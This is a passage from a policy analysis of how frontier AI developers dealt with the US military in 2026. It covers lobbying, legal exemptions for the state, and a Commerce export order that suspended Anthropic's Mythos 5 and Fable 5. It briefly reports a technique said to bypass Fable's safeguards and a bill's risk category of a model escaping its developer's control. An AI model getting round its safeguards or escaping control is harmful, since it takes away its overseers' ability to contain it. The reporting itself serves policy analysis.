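Staff had more influence at OpenAI, where pressure from employees and the public made a military contract somewhat stricter. Albergotti reported that the company spent months considering whether employees would accept its ChatGPT deal with the military. After OpenAI signed the classified agreement in February, at least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal, and OpenAI got the Pentagon to add the two surveillance clauses within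 days.

Some OpenAI employees, though, wanted the military to have ChatGPT because they did not want to give Grok an advantage, according to Albergotti. OpenAI has also brought in people with military and intelligence backgrounds. Its head of federal partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, is a veteran of defence and intelligence work, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that she was running projects with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Both appear in these roles after the company dropped its military ban, so their presence looks more like a result of that decision than a cause, though people with such backgrounds may make it harder to reverse.

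### Lobbying

Frontier developers have greatly increased their lobbying spending while selling to the military. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, both records at the time. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $2 million, about as much as the Pentagon had committed to it when they signed their 2025 agreement.

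The largest technology companies still spend more. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). All of these companies lobby on many subjects besides the military. Meta's in the second quarter included child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy.

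Most of the growth in lobbying seems to be about regulation. In the second quarter, Anthropic lobbied mainly on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and its lobbyists met officials from the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. It also reported lobbying on Pentagon purchasing. American disclosure forms don't divide spending by subject or record what lobbyists argued, so it is impossible to tell from them how much Anthropic spent lobbying on Pentagon purchasing or what it wanted.

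Lobbying spending began growing well before the dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had increased its spending in almost every quarter since the end of 2023. Lobbying firms earned a record of nearly $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by a government watchdog group, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier.

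Anthropic's lobbying spending rose about 45 per cent from the last quarter of 2025 to the first of 2026, after the dispute became public. Military revenue can hardly explain the increase, because Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon as a customer. A company needs lobbyists when the government can harm it, whether or not the government is a customer. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and still spent a record amount on lobbying. Its contract evidently did not exempt it from scrutiny, since the government delayed its newest model and in October the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents.

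The companies also lobby for different things. Anthropic helps fund Public First, a political group that supports AI safety regulation, as The Intercept (2026) reported. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Brad Carson, the former Army lawyer who criticized OpenAI's surveillance clauses, co-founded Public First. His group thus receives money from a rival of OpenAI, though readers can check his legal arguments against the text of the clauses.

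When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both asked the government to adopt AI faster and restrict China's access to advanced chips. OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws, while Anthropic asked the government to test powerful models for dangers to national security. The two companies were competing for the same Pentagon agreements at the time, so the prospect of military sales did not give them a common position on regulation.

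Competition with China is the argument AI companies share most often. OpenAI offers other countries "democratic AI" as an alternative to authoritarian versions, and in its July principles it warns that the balance of power could shift if authoritarian states have advanced AI and democracies don't. Google used a similar argument when it dropped its weapons pledge. A company can use this argument to justify sales to the American military without accepting every term. Amodei has made it at least as forcefully as anyone, in support of export controls, but he still refused "all lawful use".

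### How much the customers caused

The best evidence that a military customer changed a developer's rules comes from OpenAI's 2024 policy change. A company spokesman told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and that the new policy would provide "the ability to have these discussions". The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI rewrote its rules to let its work with the Pentagon go ahead, amid confusion over whether that work broke them.

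The change was not necessarily mostly about money. OpenAI signed its $200 million agreement 17 months after the change, and the Pentagon committed very little of that sum at the start. But the company may have had later sales in mind. One person told Fortune in 2024 that concerns about military work sometimes fade as money becomes available, and that "once you get in, you want to expand".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all loosened their rules while Joe Biden was in office, so a change of president cannot explain those early changes either. Google loosened its rules two weeks after Trump's inauguration, which is consistent with adjusting to a new administration. But DeepSeek released its R1 model in the same two weeks and alarmed the American industry, so the timing is equally consistent with Google's own explanation, which was global competition.

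The demand for "any lawful use" is different, because it began with Trump's Pentagon. Officials wrote the standard, made it policy and threatened Anthropic, the one company that refused it. One official admitted to Axios that the quarrel was useful because it showed Anthropic's three rivals what to expect in their own talks. At that point, people familiar with the talks thought it was far from certain that Google and OpenAI would accept the standard for classified work. OpenAI accepted it within weeks, and Google did so by the end of April. They probably would not have offered such terms if nobody had demanded them.

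Competition helped the Pentagon get its way, because each new signature made it clearer that a developer that refused would lose the work to a rival. OpenAI seems to have been aware of this effect on other developers. The day after it signed, it said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, because it wanted to "de-escalate" the conflict. Equal terms would also have suited OpenAI commercially, since no rival could then claim to have held out for better ones.

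Some executives probably also believe what they say about helping democracies. Altman told his staff in February that he wanted to do "the right thing, not the easy thing that looks strong but is disingenuous", according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). In its July principles, OpenAI argues that decisions about force and privacy belong to governments that answer to their publics. The argument is coherent, and Palmer Luckey makes a similar one. But OpenAI published this argument more than four months after signing the contract it justifies, so it is weak evidence of why the company signed.

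Anthropic faced the same customer, the same rivals and a much larger threat, but kept its two limits. Pentagon officials blamed Amodei's beliefs, and one told Axios that "with him, it's ideological". His beliefs are a plausible explanation for why Anthropic behaved differently. Its staff also supported the decision, and its commercial sales meant it could afford to lose the contract. But OpenAI could have afforded to lose its agreement too, so money alone does not explain why OpenAI signed and Anthropic did not.

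Even Anthropic, the developer that most resisted the Pentagon, had already changed a great deal for its military customers. During the talks, it offered to give up most of its remaining restrictions, which would have given the Pentagon nearly everything it asked for.

A state customer can also get more permissive suppliers without any developer changing its rules. xAI apparently needed little persuasion, and the Pentagon could give it work that Anthropic would not do on the department's terms. If the government keeps choosing suppliers this way, the rules that apply to military AI will loosen even if no developer changes its policy.

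## Whether the state is exempt from restrictions on AI

A law, unlike a developer's policy, can bind the Pentagon no matter which supplier it chooses. But critics of AI regulation predict that AI laws will restrict companies and citizens while exempting armies and intelligence agencies. Much existing law supports that prediction for the military. The events of 2026 support it less, because an American order that cut off access to two of the most capable models also took one of them away from parts of the National Security Agency (NSA).

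### Exemptions already in law

The clearest exemption is in Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers a private company that builds a targeting system for an army as well as the army itself. Because it depends on the system's purpose, the Act applies to police use of drone-video software borrowed from the army.

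One reason for the exemption is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act's preamble adds that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. The exemption still leaves a gap, because no member state has to replace the Act's rules with its own.

Frontier models are seldom exclusively military. A developer may sell the same chatbot to schools and to a defence ministry. According to the preamble, the developer must then comply with the Act because it also sells to civilians, but the ministry can use the product for defence without following the Act's rules for users. This is close to what the critics predict, though the ministry does benefit from whatever testing the developer had to do for its other customers.

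The Act gives the police much less freedom than the army. It bans live facial recognition by police in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding kidnapping victims or preventing a terrorist attack, and it normally requires a court or an independent authority to approve each use. It also bans social scoring by both governments and companies. These limits on coercion at home probably matter more to most Europeans than rules for AI weapons would. They are weakest where policing overlaps with national security, because an intelligence agency could use the same cameras and claim the exemption.

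The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must apply its principles to their own public authorities but have more choice about how to deal with private companies. However, the treaty does not cover national defence, and each government may exempt activities that protect national security, provided that these respect international law and democratic institutions.

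American rules for the government's own use of AI have a similar gap. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep it under human oversight. No private company has to do this for its own AI, so here the government restricts itself more than it restricts others. But the memo does not cover national security systems, which include the military's classified networks.

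California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its definition of such a risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. A state has little power to regulate federal agencies, so the exclusion may reflect only legal caution. The same exclusion matters more in a federal bill, because Congress can regulate those agencies.

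### Whom the bills in Congress would bind

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, has this exclusion. The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model would have to do so in one of these ways:

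- by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition then excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

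If a model controlling an autonomous weapon killed 60 people in one attack without human oversight, the attack would seem to fit the definition, because it might be murder if a person did it. But the exclusion would apply if the Pentagon used the weapon lawfully. No statute bans lethal autonomous weapons, so the bill would not make developers plan for this use, one of the two that Anthropic refused to allow.

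The exclusion is narrower than the EU's because it applies to a kind of risk, not to models sold to the military. A developer's plan has to cover each of its frontier models, so a developer that made a special version for the Pentagon would still have to protect that version from theft and assess whether it might escape control. The Pentagon's lawyers could argue that an escape during a lawful exercise also counts as lawful government activity, but that reading is strained.

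A model that the government trained for itself would probably avoid the bill's main duties. They apply to a "large frontier developer", which must have had more than $50 million in gross revenues over three years and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A military laboratory might spend that much, but it is funded by Congress and has no revenues in the ordinary sense. This matters little at present, because the Pentagon buys its frontier models from companies, but it would matter a great deal if the government decided to build its own.

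Companies would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill's co-author. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside body to check their precautions. According to PolicyRisk, the Commerce Department could suspend or limit the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final one would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

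Commerce could use this emergency power on a model that the military relied on, but only because of some danger other than lawful government use. It could also limit a model without suspending it, so it could presumably stop public sales while letting agencies keep using the model. That would create the gap between state and citizen that the bill's critics fear, though nothing in these powers requires Commerce to write such an order.

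Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and two others have joined it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare all three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
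- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anybody uses them, including the companies' own staff.

Hashim and colleagues describe duties only for developers. They mention no duties for the agencies that use the models and no exemption for models built for the military. The bills' effect on a military buyer therefore depends on definitions. If handing a model to the Pentagon counts as a release, MONITOR's regulator could delay a military purchase. If it doesn't, the Pentagon could use a model before the regulator approved it for public release. The SAFE AI draft leaves less room for such a gap because it requires tests before any use.

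The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In military cases, this could conflict with a 1988 Supreme Court decision that shields contractors from some lawsuits over equipment built to government-approved designs. Unless Congress resolved the conflict, a developer might be liable for what its model did to a hospital's computers but not for what the same model did in a weapon.

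Amodei's November proposal also targets developers, so a block on risky training would restrict the army too unless Congress exempted the army's contractors.

The White House has begun to set rules without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, is one of the task force's vice chairs. The deadline applies to the companies that sell to the Pentagon, but not to the Pentagon itself.

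### Anthropic's own restriction in April

The first important limit on access in 2026 came from a company, Anthropic. In early April it withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to more than 40 companies and other organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

Only some parts of the government got access to the model. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the NSA was using it, and the Commerce Department's testing centre reportedly was too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian government networks, did not have access, although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. Staff cuts and turmoil at CISA may have slowed the agency down, though Axios could not establish this.

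The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while telling a court that they were a threat, as Axios noted. In this case, an intelligence agency was exempt from the government's own ban.

Civilian departments also had good reasons to want the model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) gives the examples of the Energy Department and the Treasury, which help protect the electric grid and the financial system. But the White House budget office was cautious. Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026) quotes an email in which the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, wrote that officials wanted safeguards in place "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". Banks and software companies could already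 use Mythos Preview.

By the end of the month, the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain designation and adopt new models, including Mythos, Axios reported. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government purchasing law, said that when the government regulates by contract, the agency that negotiates the contract ends up making policy for the whole administration. Other agencies then look for exceptions because they don't want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

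The White House also seems to have had some say over which companies received Mythos. The Wall Street Journal reported that the government opposed Anthropic's plan to offer it to more companies, arguing that there was not enough computing power. Anthropic told Axios that computing was "not a constraint" but confirmed that it was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in".

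Axios's account of the objection does not go as far as saying that officials feared new users would slow the model down for agencies. If they did fear this, they were putting the state's access ahead of everyone else's. Anthropic later expanded the program to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, so the objection did not limit access for long.

### A voluntary review and agencies without guidance

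An executive order in early June made some of these informal arrangements official. It encourages developers to submit powerful new models for a 30-day government review before releasing them. Developers can also work with agencies to choose "trusted partners" for early access, according to the Miami Herald. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, adds that CISA had 30 days to issue directives that would, among other things, help civilian agencies get advanced models "where appropriate".

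If developers cooperate, which the order does not require, the government will regularly see new models up to a month before the public does. Testing a model is different from using it in operations, but a security agency that helps test a model also learns what it can do and may find uses that outsiders have not yet thought of.

Many civilian agencies were still far from having such an advantage. Shortly after the order, Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) reported that senior technology officials across the government were frustrated. Five people told the outlet that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had not properly briefed agencies on how to get or use Mythos. One said that agencies were "arbitrarily blocked" while companies used such models, and described a general prohibition on dealing further with Anthropic. Anthropic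 ended up briefing federal technology chiefs itself in early May.

Some officials complained that they had no access to Mythos, and others that they lacked directions for using it to scan their networks. One of the five people said that the cyber office had lobbied for broader access in some cases. The same person warned that Mythos was no "magical silver bullet" because staff would still have to check every flaw it reported and decide what to do about it. All five spoke anonymously, and the office did not respond to a request for comment.

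Intelligence agencies already had access by then, so the government favored the parts of itself with the most power to spy. But a department that pays pensions or runs hospitals had less access than a software company in the program.

### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a more limited group.

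Three days later, Anthropic received the export order that led it to shut off both models for everyone. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and its other models stayed available.

A Commerce Department order can apply to foreigners inside the United States because American export law treats giving them controlled technology much like sending it abroad. Lawyers call this a deemed export. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The law firm warned companies that the order could also cover indirect access, for example when a foreign employee uses an office program that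 sends requests to the model in the background.

Schneier's description of Fable as a "dangerous munition" is probably imprecise. The State Department keeps the main list of munitions, while Commerce mostly controls products that also have civilian uses.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic thought the letter had been prompted by a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

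This is one side's account, and officials may have had evidence that they did not share. Anthropic would have found it hard to get that evidence through a lawsuit, because the main export statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. The company complied, objected in public and negotiated.

Anthropic repeated in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It believed this order met none of these criteria.

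### What happened to the NSA

As worded, the order would not have barred the NSA from using either model, because it restricted only foreigners and the agency employs American citizens. Export regulations also exempt many transfers to US government agencies. The government and all other Americans could therefore legally keep using both models, but Anthropic's shutdown affected nearly everyone.

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports, citing two anonymous sources, that some NSA analysts learned on Friday 19 June that they would lose access to Mythos. The article attributes the loss to the export order. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation is an unlikely explanation, because it had been in force for months and had not kept the NSA from using Anthropic's models.

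Anthropic had announced a week earlier that it was disabling the models for all customers, so either these analysts kept Mythos 5 for a week longer than others or the notice reached them late. The second source told Defense One that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. That fits Anthropic's statement, since the order did not cover Mythos Preview.

The Economist's defence editor, citing an American official, gave a different account. The NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, had reportedly lost access to Mythos because their permission to use it came through Anthropic's early-access program. This is hard to reconcile with the order, unless the program's members had already moved to Mythos 5.

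Senator Mark Warner had said that, according to the NSA's director, Mythos needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems". The same official said Warner had misunderstood an authorised test. Even so, the agency had a model that was very useful for testing its defences, and its own government's order took the newest version away from some of the people using it.

| | Mythos Preview, April to early June | After the order of 12 June |
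|---|---|---|
| NSA | In use by mid-April | Parts lost Mythos 5; may have kept earlier versions |
| Commerce's testing centre | Reportedly testing it | Unclear |
| CISA | No access in April | Unclear |
| Other civilian agencies | Many blocked or without guidance | Some were cleared for Mythos 5 on 26 June |
| Selected companies | More than 40 organisations at first, later about 150 | Lost Mythos 5; some were cleared on 26 June |
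| The public | No access | Lost Fable 5 until July |

No agency is publicly known to have kept Mythos 5 throughout, though one could have done so in secret. The NSA also had earlier versions, which may have served it nearly as well. But companies with Mythos Preview could in principle have kept it too, since the order did not restrict that model for anyone.

### Who got the models back first

On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave permission in a letter after two weeks of intensive talks. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) described the recipients as trusted partners and noted that Fable,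 the public version, was still offline.

Four days later the Commerce Department finished its review and lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The favoured institutions waited 14 days and the public waited 19 days, so the agencies on the list regained access about five days before the public, as did large companies. It is unclear whether the NSA was on the list or when all its analysts got Mythos 5 back.

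The order looks more like a hurried reaction to a reported weakness in Fable's safeguards than an attempt to keep the models for the state. Officials who wanted to keep them for the state would have arranged the NSA's access before cutting off everyone else, and they could have written the order to let Anthropic go on serving agencies. Once officials had time to choose, though, they did let some users, including government agencies, have a powerful model while others had to wait.

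The method matters more than the five days, because Commerce showed that it could remove a commercial product from the whole market with one letter and then restore it customer by customer. A later order could last for months, and officials would know to protect the NSA's access first. They would not need a new statute and, in most cases, would not have to defend the decision before a judge.

The difference between Fable and Mythos has lasted much longer than the order. Ordinary customers get the model with its safeguards, while approved organisations can get one with fewer. Anthropic designed this arrangement, and it would probably exist without any government restriction. It gives approved agencies an ability that most citizens lack, but approved companies get it too.

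The exemptions in written law are even more durable. Article 2(3) of the AI Act needs no renewal, so European armies will remain outside the Act until the EU amends it. If Congress passes a bill with the July exclusion for lawful federal activity, the Pentagon will have a similar exemption for as long as the statute stands, whatever happens to any particular model.
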